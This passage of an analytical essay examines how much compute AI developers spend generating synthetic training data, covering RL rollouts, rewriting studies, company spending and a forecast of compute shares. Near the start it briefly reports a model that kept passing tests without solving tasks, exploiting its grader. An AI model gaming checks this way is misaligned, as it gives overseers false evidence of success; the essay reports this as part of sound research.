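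*Olmo 3* offers indirect evidence for this. When its developers trained a preliminary model to imitate more of a stronger model's reasoning, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though the stronger model scored 83.2. They concluded that imitation was close to its limit. Reinforcement learning continued to help. They extended the larger model's run from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped for lack of compute, before its performance had fully levelled off. But the preliminary model was imitating another AI system, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of learning from people.

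The argument also depends on having a reliable grader. Reflection's model kept finding new ways to pass tests without solving the task, and the developers had to update the judge's instructions during the run. Where no reliable grader exists, more rollouts may only make the model better at exploiting flaws in the grader it has.

### What counts as synthetic data

Denain and Wu include reinforcement learning in a model's final training run but put synthetic data generation under other research and development, so the compute used to write a solution can fall in either category. It counts as training if the model learns from the solution during reinforcement learning, and as synthetic data generation if the developer saves the solution and uses it to train another model. Reflection used both methods. It used solutions from an earlier version of its model to prepare one of the experts for reinforcement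 learning, and it later had both experts write examples for the final model.

Epoch AI also notes that when a large model writes data for a smaller one, the smaller model's training compute could arguably include the compute used to train the large model.

The share of compute attributed to synthetic data can change many times over depending on whether rollouts are counted. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours of experiments and, separately, about 3,500 for generating tasks and environments. Counting only the tasks and environments, synthetic data took 5% of the total. If rollouts are counted too, and they took 80% of the chip time in the experiments, as in many of the systems above, the share is about 81%.

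When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, the distinction hardly affected a company's totals. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. The proportion was much larger for Reflection. Pre-training used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips, which would come to about 7.1 million chip-hours over four weeks. At the peak split between generating and training chips, about 5.8 million of those would have gone to generation, more than half of the chip-hours for the two phases combined. If reinforcement learning were counted as training, none of those 5.8 million chip-hours would be counted as compute for synthetic data.

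## What extra generation compute buys

Generating more data is worth the compute only if it improves the final model more than using the same chips to train a larger model, or to train the same model for longer. So we can't tell from the large share of chip-hours that Reflection spent on rollouts whether it generated too much data or too little.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose a developer divides a fixed budget C between training (T) and generation (G), and each has diminishing returns. The best split is the one where the last unit of compute improves the model equally in both uses. If Q is the quality of the final model:

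∂Q/∂T = ∂Q/∂G, with T + G = C

If the last unit of compute used for generation improves the model more than the last unit used for training, the developer should move compute from training to generation until the two improvements are equal. A company with a fixed stock of chips should measure this compute in chip-hours. If a FLOP of generation takes three times as much chip time as a FLOP of training, it has to improve the model three times as much to be an equally good use of the chips.

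Suppose, using invented numbers, that Q = 30 ln T + 10 ln G and the budget is 100 units. The last column shows how much of the budget the developer could give up and still reach the same quality with the best split.

| Training | Generation | Gain from one more unit of training | Gain from one more unit of generation | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.30 | 10 | 45% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 9% |
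| 75 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 12% |

In this example, generating almost no data is very wasteful, but a developer who generates half or twice the optimal amount loses little.

Synthetic data may also be less useful than real data. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this by multiplying the compute a synthetic task takes by 1/κ, where κ is the task's usefulness as a fraction of a real task's. A task that is half as useful therefore counts as taking twice as much compute. With this adjustment, the best model size and the best amount of each kind of data all grow as powers of total compute.

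### The best share of synthetic data

In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani (2025) uses learning theory to derive the best mix of real and synthetic data. Synthetic data helps when real data is scarce, but its distribution differs somewhat from that of real data, so test error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find the best mix of web text and AI-rewritten text. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote unfiltered web pages, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The best mixes contained about 30% rewritten text. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mix that was one-third rewritten text reached the same loss (prediction error on held-out text) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained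 on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

*BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar speed-up. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter student needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy of a model trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times. Some of this came from better source pages, since DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection from a different web collection.

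Neither of these speed-ups counts the compute used for generation. To include it, let R be the share of training tokens that are synthetic, Nt the size of the generator and Ns the size of the student. If the generator reads one source token for each token it writes, each synthetic token takes 4 FLOP per generator parameter, compared with 6 per student parameter to train on it. So:

corrected speed-up = reported speed-up / (1 + 2R × Nt / 3Ns)

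In chip time, the second term in the brackets is three times as large if generation runs at a third of training's utilization. The table assumes that 40% of the *BeyondWeb* training tokens were synthetic, the share Maini and colleagues describe for their comparisons. It counts all the generation compute toward one student.

| Study | Generator | Student | Reported speed-up | Counting generation in FLOP | Counting generation in chip time |
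|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 billion | 5–10 | 2.0–3.9 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Maini and colleagues | 8 billion | 8 billion | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Maini and colleagues | 3 billion | 8 billion | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Tramel gets similar figures for *BeyondWeb*, 5.8 and 6.9 in FLOP, by treating every training token as synthetic and ignoring the compute the generator uses to process its input. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models on the same text, so each model's share of the generation compute was small. If they had trained only one small model, generation could have cancelled the whole speed-up they found.

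Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included generation in the budget before they looked for the best mix. They fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F

The first two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and it depends on the share of rewritten text. F is a penalty for repeating natural text too often. The budget is:

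total compute = 6ND + 4Nt × R × D

In their first set of experiments, natural text was plentiful, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase, whose generator has 1.7 billion parameters. If rewriting took no compute, the best share of rewrites would be about 33% at any budget. Once they counted the compute for rewriting, the best share fell below 10% at their smallest budget, 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best student size for that budget is about 290 million parameters, so rewriting a token takes about four times as much compute as training the student on it.

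At 10²² FLOP, the student has 22 billion parameters, and rewriting a token takes about 5% as much compute as training on it. The formula predicted that the best share of rewritten text would be 32%. Roberts and colleagues trained four models of this size, with 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text, and the 32% model had the lowest loss on general web text. Generating the rewritten text for that model took about 1.6% of the FLOP, but it would take about a tenth of the chip time at the measured speed of the FinePhrase pipeline.

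According to the fitted curves, a model trained only on natural text would need about 32 times the compute to match the student, with five times as many tokens and six times the model size. This is an extrapolation, since no run used more than 10²² FLOP. The student also benefited from a generator that someone else had trained, using 11 times as much compute as the student's run. That generator had been trained on a lot of code that was missing from the student's web text, and about a third of the average improvement over 16 test sources came from one source, a collection of programming languages. A developer who had to train the generator first would already have a model with a slightly better average score than the student.

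Roberts and colleagues' second set of experiments is closer to the situation of a leading company, which has no stronger model to learn from. They limited the web text to 5 billion tokens and used it to train a generator the same size as the student. They then fine-tuned the generator to follow instructions, using 7 million tokens of a stronger model's rewrites.

As the budget for a 3-billion-parameter student rose eightfold, the best share of rewrites tested went from 13% to 71%, and generation's share of the total FLOP went from 8% to 32%. Both shares rose because further passes over the same natural text stop helping and then do harm. Bits per byte is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of test text, so lower is better. At the largest budget, the best mixture scored about 1.165 bits per byte. The run on natural text alone ended at 1.512, and its best checkpoint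 scored 1.241.

These results are based on the assumption that a FLOP of generation takes no more chip time than a FLOP of training. If it took three times as much, generation would take up 59% of the chip time for the mixture with 71% rewrites, and the best share of rewrites would probably be lower. The best share also depends on what the model is for. In the first set of experiments, it reached 100% for maths and code. In the second, at the two smallest budgets, the 3-billion-parameter student answered questions best with no rewrites.

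### A larger generator or more samples

Developers used to have the strongest model available write solutions for other models to learn from. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weaker model would be a better use of the same compute. One solution from a Google model with 27 billion parameters takes about as much compute as three from a 9-billion-parameter model in the same family. The researchers compared the two models at this ratio on a standard set of maths problems and kept every solution with the right final answer.

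With the same generation compute, the smaller model solved 11% more of the problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its rate of faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer was also 7% higher. Its solutions were still better training data. A separate 7-billion-parameter student scored about 6% higher in relative terms when trained on them, and even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more when trained on them than on its own solutions. Every student trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison does not show whether more training would have been better still.

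The advantage depends on how often the smaller model can solve the problems, and it disappears on problems that only the best model can solve. Suppose the larger model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, so that ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct solution. The same compute allows 30 attempts by the smaller model. If the smaller model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, its chance of producing at least one correct solution is 79%, but if it succeeds in 2%, the chance is 45%.

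Rewriting is easier than solving problems, so small generators do well at it. Kang and colleagues compared generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better text than the 3-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model used nearly nine times as much compute per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, but its text was no better, and in the encyclopedia style it was worse.

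Maini and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Its average score on 14 benchmarks was 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion, compared with 45.5% without synthetic data. They did not hold total compute constant across these runs. Including the compute for reading its input, the 3-billion-parameter generator used about as many FLOP as training the student, and the 8-billion-parameter one used 2.7 times as many. Moving from the 3-billion to the 8-billion-parameter generator therefore raised total compute by more than 80% and the average score by 0.4 points.

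A generator's own benchmark scores also didn't predict how useful its text was. Among four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the one with the lowest scores produced the best training data, although the four students trained on their text scored within about a point of each other.

Generator size matters more when generated text makes up more of the student's training data. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on rewrites from generators of different sizes. When rewrites made up 13% of the training mix, a 550-million-parameter generator did slightly better than a 3-billion-parameter one. When they made up all of it, the larger generator was clearly better, by 0.069 bits per byte.

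### More answers to the same problems

A developer can also have the generator answer each problem many times. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 answer a fixed set of 1,833 maths questions until it had 32 correct answers for each. They then trained student models on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 correct answers to each question.

An 8-billion-parameter student scored 29.3% on held-out questions with one answer each and 38.6% with 32. The second answer added 2.5 points. The last 16 together added 1.9, or about 0.12 points each. Guo and colleagues describe this pattern with a simple curve, where P(r) is the student's accuracy after training on r answers per question:

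P(r) = P∞ − A × r^(−α)

Each answer has some chance of demonstrating a given skill or step of reasoning. The first few answers cover the common ones, and later answers mostly repeat these but occasionally add a rare one. P∞ is the accuracy ceiling for that set of questions and that generator. A curve fitted to results with up to 16 answers predicted accuracy at 32 answers to within half a percentage point on average. A stronger generator raises the ceiling. With a weaker generator, the same student levelled off at about 34%.

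A developer who wants more examples can instead collect more questions. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of training examples for each. The approaches did about equally well when there were few examples, but new questions did better when there were many. On a broader set of science and technology problems, the advantage of new questions kept growing as the number of examples increased.

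Guo and colleagues did not count generation compute, but counting it would probably not change this ranking. Both approaches use one accepted answer per example, so they need similar amounts of generation unless the new questions are harder or finding them takes compute.

Rewriting also has diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 164,000 web documents totalling 200 million tokens and had an 8-billion-parameter model write up to 32 versions of each. A 300-million-parameter model trained with 32 versions did as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and the gains had nearly levelled off by then. The generator wrote about 3.7 billion tokens to match the benefit of about 96 million additional real ones, or nearly 40 for each.

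Kim and colleagues ignored compute because they wanted to know how far a small amount of text could go. By the usual formulas, generating the 32 versions took about 2.6 times as many FLOP as training the student, not counting the compute the generator used to process its input. That might be acceptable for a developer with no more text to train on, but one who still had fresh web pages would do much better to use those.

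### Stricter filtering

Stricter filtering discards more tokens, so each token kept takes more compute to generate. It is worthwhile only if the gain in data quality outweighs the loss of data or the extra compute needed to replace it.

Checking answers did not always meet this standard. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment without checking for correctness, so the training data also included wrong solutions. The student models did about as well, even when both versions used exactly the same questions. If a generator is right half the time, dropping the check would halve the generation compute per training example.

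This probably works because a strong generator's wrong solutions still contain many good steps for a weaker student to imitate. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the smaller model's solutions contained more faulty reasoning but still made better training data. But in reinforcement learning, the grader's scores determine what the model learns, so a developer cannot simply drop the grader.

Filtering the source text before generation can be more efficient than using a larger generator. Maini and colleagues rewrote two sets of web pages, one chosen at random and one selected for quality, and mixed each set of rewrites with the same good web text. The student model scored 48.6% with the random pages and 49.2% with the selected ones. This 0.6-point gain exceeded the 0.4-point gain from replacing a 3-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter one. Filtering first also avoids using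 generation compute on poor pages.

### Where returns flatten

Generated data often stops helping because it becomes repetitive. In Maini and colleagues' longer training runs, the advantage from rewriting web pages only as questions and answers levelled off, while rewriting them in a mixture of formats and styles kept helping. Asking a model to continue existing documents added little. A model trained on the continuations scored 46.2%, compared with 45.5% for one trained on the same text repeated twice, and did no better than one trained on fresh web text.

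When the generator is large, producing data until the gains level off can take a lot of compute. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studies synthetic maths data that, according to Roberts and colleagues, came from a 123-billion-parameter generator and stopped bringing much improvement at about 300 billion tokens. The paper's budget did not include generation. Generating that many tokens would take about five times as many FLOP as training an 8-billion-parameter student on them.

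Kim and colleagues increased the benefit of the same rewrites from the equivalent of 1.48 times as much real text to 1.64 times by joining all the versions of a document into one long document, with the original at the end. Inserting generated explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80. But training also used more compute, because the student could now train for about five times as many steps before it started to overfit. For the joined rewrites, this roughly doubles the total compute for writing and training combined. With the shorter training schedule, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions.

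Errors and gaps in the generator's knowledge can also accumulate. Kang and colleagues had a model write textbook chapters from little more than keywords. Student models trained only on these chapters did notably worse than those trained on web text. A mix with one-third textbook chapters overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did not. In the extreme case, called "model collapse", each model trains on the previous one's output and rare knowledge disappears. Tramel points out that this happens when synthetic data replaces real data in each round, and that mixing in real data prevents it.

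Generated data can still help when the generator is no better than the student. In Roberts and colleagues' second set of experiments, students beat generators of their own size that had trained on the same web text. Kim and colleagues tested the least promising version, in which a model writes text without any source document and a new model of the same design trains on it. This helped a single student, but averaging the predictions of many such students worked no better than averaging those of ordinary models, so the generated text had no lasting benefit. Rewrites of real documents improved even these averages, although a stronger model wrote them.

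New material from outside the generator, such as source documents or real questions, is the most reliable way to restore returns. Producing useful new material with the generator itself is harder. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 turn their existing questions into about four times as many new ones. With the same number of training examples, students learned less from answers to the new questions than from additional answers to the old ones. Guo and colleagues suggest that generated questions might still be worthwhile with a larger budget or for other tasks.

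## How much AI companies spend on generating data, now and in forecasts

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, so outsiders have to estimate how much goes to generating data. The best evidence is indirect. Researchers take a company's total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) and subtract a rough estimate of what it paid for the training runs behind its released models. The remainder includes spending on data generation as well as other R&D.

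### What final training runs leave over

Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final training runs, including both pre-training and post-training of released models, took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024. At two Chinese companies, the share was 22.6% for MiniMax in the 12 months to September 2025 and 12.3% for Z.ai in the 12 months to June 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in total, MiniMax $141 million and Z.ai $216 million.

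For most models, Denain and Wu started from an estimate of the training run's FLOP and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and costs $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. Across their full ranges for utilization and price, it would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They ran 50,000 simulations with random draws from these ranges. Each simulation applied the same utilization and price to every model, so errors for different models would not cancel out. They also matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's development before its release.

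The MiniMax estimate is the least certain, because MiniMax has not published enough about its video model Hailuo 02 to pin down the model's training cost. Denain and Wu put that cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

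The spending total is also uncertain. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI, which published Denain and Wu's work, puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give almost the same amount for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in that quarter, one of the totals is wrong or they measure different things. A higher 12-month total would mean that final training runs made up a smaller share of spending.

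Epoch AI's total for OpenAI's R&D compute comes from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to Epoch AI, the reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI spread the expense over those years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and, with the training compute, $5 billion of R&D compute. If the period were three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion, and final training runs would take 8% of it instead of 9.6%.

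Most of the cost of OpenAI's final runs was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The true cost would be near either extreme only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction. Even if final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI thinks, about 80% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending would still have gone to something else.

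OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion. About 7% of that paid for final training runs, and 26%, or $1.8 billion, paid for inference to serve customers. The other two-thirds, or $4.5 billion, paid for synthetic data, experiments, models that OpenAI never released and any other research. Outsiders can't separate these uses, and Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with synthetic data taking either 2% or 50% of OpenAI's compute.

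The 7% also includes some data generation, because Denain and Wu count rollouts as part of training. This was probably a small amount for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on.

A company can also get synthetic data from a competitor's chips. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chips did the inference, so the compute would not be part of MiniMax's R&D total. But even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, this would be about 130 billion tokens, far less than the trillions that companies use for pre-training.

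### What company accounts add

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) covers the filing's partial breakdown, in which most of the expense went to R&D and Anthropic estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

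This split sets only a very loose limit on how much Anthropic could have spent on generating data. Data generation would have cost about $1.8 billion in six months if it took 20% of the total, or about $450 million if it took 5%. Either amount would fit easily within the R&D part.

The table below compares the split at four companies. The Anthropic figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI, which used press reports of the company's projections near the end of that year. For OpenAI in 2025, Epoch AI estimates a roughly even split between R&D and inference, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion in total spending.

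| Company | Period | R&D compute | Serving customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than $3 billion | more than 50% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
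| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The R&D share is an upper limit on what a company could spend on generating data, because it also covers training models and other research. Z.ai's share is high mainly because it had few customers to serve.

### The shares in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean also estimates the share of a leading company's compute that goes to each use. He calls these shares a "best guess", whereas he considers his estimates of chip production informed. The shares for 2027 also depend heavily on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. The table below gives his shares. Some columns do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

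| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Data generation | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Running the AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
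| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Average chips, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 9 million | 12 million | 15 million |

Dean bases the 2024 share for training runs on two jobs at OpenAI, each using 100,000 H100s: four months of pre-training and two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Together these take 650,000 chip-months, a little over half of the 1.2 million in the share (40% of 250,000 chips for a year). He expects no large pre-training runs in 2027, when the company would keep improving the model it trained in 2026, mostly through post-training.

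**Experiments.** Dean's 4% for 2024 comes to 10,000 H100s. He expects this share to grow the most because a large number of AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. His 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which R&D other than final training runs took about 66% of OpenAI's compute spending. Dean's shares for data generation, experiments and running AI researchers add up to only 25%. Either training runs that never led to a released model account for the other 41%, or at least one of his three shares is too low.

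**Running the AI researchers.** In 2024 this category covered employees' use of early versions of models for research tasks. Dean keeps its share at 6% throughout 2027 because a company that ran more AI researchers would have too few chips left for their experiments.

The share of OpenAI's chips used to serve customers has the best support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean allows for growth during the year and for the text that users typed in, and gets about 2 trillion tokens a day. He calculates that 75,000 H100s, or 30–33% of OpenAI's chips, could process about that many at 10% utilization. That share is fairly close to the 26% of spending that Epoch AI's figures imply.

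To estimate the compute needed for monitoring, Dean assumes that a model using a tenth of the usual inference compute checks half of all the text. Monitoring would then take a twentieth as much compute as serving customers and running AI researchers combined. That is about 1% of total compute in late 2027, but his table lists 4%.

Dean is least consistent about data generation. In his table, its share of compute falls from 27% to 22% over 2027, but in his explanation of the table it grows to about 30%, and in his summary he rounds it to 20%. Even with the falling share in the table, data generation would use more chips, rising from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.9 million in early 2027 and 3.3 million by the end of that year.

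That growth is possible because the company in Dean's forecast more than doubles its stock of chips during 2027. If the stock stayed at 7 million, a 22% share would be about 1.5 million chips, a fifth fewer than at the start of the year. The forecast's shares therefore don't show how a company with fixed hardware would divide its compute.

His 20% also excludes rollouts, which he counts as training. Post-training takes 40% of training compute in 2024, 60% in 2026 and 95% in late 2027. If three-quarters of post-training compute went to generating rollouts, as in many published reinforcement learning runs, data generation would take about 32% of all compute in 2024 and 38% in 2026. It would peak at 47% in early 2027 and fall to 36% by the end of that year. These totals are probably somewhat too high because some post-training is not reinforcement learning.

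### Reworking the 2024 example

Dean gives an example of how OpenAI might have used 50,000 H100s to generate data in 2024, with two models as generators. One is Orion, a large OpenAI model that he assumes takes as much compute to run as a standard model with 2 trillion parameters. It would generate 5 trillion tokens, and OpenAI would train on all of them. The other is GPT-4o, which he assumes has 200 billion active parameters. It would generate 500 trillion tokens, and OpenAI would keep one in 16 after searching for good answers and grading them.

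| | Orion | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 5 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Tokens kept | 5 trillion | about 31 trillion |
| FLOP for all tokens written | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP for each token kept | 4 × 10¹² | 6.4 × 10¹² |

GPT-4o uses a tenth as much compute as Orion for each token it generates, but 60% more for each token OpenAI keeps, because OpenAI filters out so much of GPT-4o's output.

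The two generators together use 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Dean's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁶ for data generation in 2024. But his table implies twice as much, since 20% of its total budget of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 5 × 10²⁶. The difference is probably due to utilization. Dean calculates the total budget at 30% utilization, while 50,000 H100s would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at about 16%. Generation usually runs at lower utilization than training, so 2.5 × 10²⁶ is more plausible. In either case, generating the data would take 20% of the company's chips.

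Dean also says that the data would allow about 10²⁶ FLOP of post-training for GPT-4o. By the usual formula, one training pass over the 36 trillion tokens takes only 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating the data would take about five times as many FLOP as that pass. It would also take about seven times as many chips, occupying 50,000 H100s for a year, compared with about 7,000 for the training pass at the 20% utilization that Dean assumes for post-training.

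The result of this example depends heavily on the acceptance rate. To end up with the same 36 trillion tokens, OpenAI would need about 6% of its compute if it kept one GPT-4o token in four, and about 75% if it kept one in 64. Dean gives no evidence for the rate used in the example, one in 16.

Utilization matters about as much. The published pipelines for rewriting text ran at 3–11% utilization. At those rates, generating the tokens in Dean's example would take 63,000–232,000 H100s for a year, or 25–93% of OpenAI's chips. The upper end of that range is unlikely, because OpenAI's software is probably more efficient than most of those pipelines and Dean assumes Orion runs in a low-precision number format that can double a chip's speed. But 20% of OpenAI's chips could easily be too few for this much data.

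The same arithmetic gives the number of tokens his shares would produce in 2027. Dean expects the company's models to average 10 trillion parameters at the start of the year. At 16% utilization, 1.9 million H100 equivalents could then generate about 120 trillion tokens in three months. The 2024 example produces roughly as many in the same time with 50,000 chips, because GPT-4o is one-fiftieth the size. Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the models to 2 trillion parameters by the end of the year. The company could then generate about 1,000 trillion tokens in three months, with less than twice as many chips as at the start of the year.

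### Where the 20% figure comes from

Later articles repeat the claim that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. The figure comes from Dean's table, and he cites no document or interview for it. His example does not independently support the figure, because he starts with 20% of OpenAI's chips and finds a plausible way to keep them busy. His estimate for serving customers, by contrast, starts with a public statement about how much text OpenAI was producing.

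There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate. Epoch AI's figures are compatible with the 20% estimate but can't confirm it, since they don't separate data generation from other research. A fifth of OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill for 2024 would be about $1.4 billion, or 30% of the $4.5 billion that didn't go to final training runs or serving customers. A share of 10% or 40% would also fit.

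### How the forecast for 2026 has held up

Later estimates are available for some of the assumptions in Dean's April 2025 forecast. He expected a leading company to use an average of 4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.3–2.2 million). It thinks another year of roughly fourfold growth is likely, which would give OpenAI about 7 million by the end of 2026 and, with steady growth, an average of about 3.8 million over the year.

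| Assumption | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips at the end of 2024, in H100 equivalents | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million | about 0.9 million |
| Leading company's average in 2026 | 4 million | about 3.8 million |
| World total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16 billion |
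| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| Share serving customers in 2025 | 30% | about 50% at OpenAI, 40% at Anthropic |
| Share serving customers in 2026 | 28% | less than a third at Anthropic, first half of the year |

Dean's chip counts have been accurate so far, but he expected the chips to be cheaper. His forecast of $30 billion for 4 million H100 equivalents comes to $7,500 per H100 equivalent for the year, while OpenAI's commitments come to about $13,000. By May 2026, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. Elsewhere in the same forecast, Dean puts compute costs at $16 billion for 2025 and $40 billion for 2026. The 2025 figure is the same as the one reported for OpenAI.

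Anthropic's spending is closer to his $30 billion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half, so if the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total would be about $29 billion.

The forecast was less accurate about how OpenAI would divide its compute. Dean expected 30% to go to customers in 2025, but the actual share was about half. If OpenAI cut Dean's other shares in proportion, data generation would fall from 20% to about 14%. For a company with OpenAI's $50 billion of compute commitments in 2026, that difference would be about $3 billion. Anthropic's split in the first half of 2026 is much closer to Dean's forecast for that year.

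## What automated researchers would need generated data for

Most generated data today teaches models to do things people can already do. If AI systems took over AI research, they would also need examples better than any human could provide, and material about techniques no person has written about. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examines both needs in the organisation's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, and expects them to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it.

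Davidson isn't worried about the quantity of data, because a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep multiplying the amount it trains on. He thinks it would probably have to shrink its training runs for progress to become very fast. He allows for one large increase, from grading each intermediate step of a long task. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the end result, so this would give far more feedback per task, but a company can make that change only once.

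### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data a company could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of an expert designing an experiment is at about this level, and so is an exercise in which a model has to rebuild a complex program that people wrote. He admits the concept is vague, partly because a company can rework an expert's demonstration until it is no longer clear whose work it is.

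Past improvements in data quality, from filtering web text to paying experts, have brought data closer to this ceiling. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples.

A company can't hire anyone to demonstrate skills beyond those of human experts, so AI systems would have to construct that data themselves. This would use chip time, whereas the company gets expert demonstrations by paying wages.

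A rough conversion from prices to tokens suggests how much chip time AI-built tasks could take. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use training environments, and several put the price of a single task at $200–2,000. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) cites a price of $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, then a leading model. At that price, $2,000 buys about 133 million tokens. If an AI system needed that many to build one excellent task, a million tasks would take 133 trillion tokens. Generating them would take 13 days at the inference capacity Chan and colleagues estimate for OpenAI. So a company with plenty of money and few spare chips would have good reason to keep hiring experts as long as they could still help.

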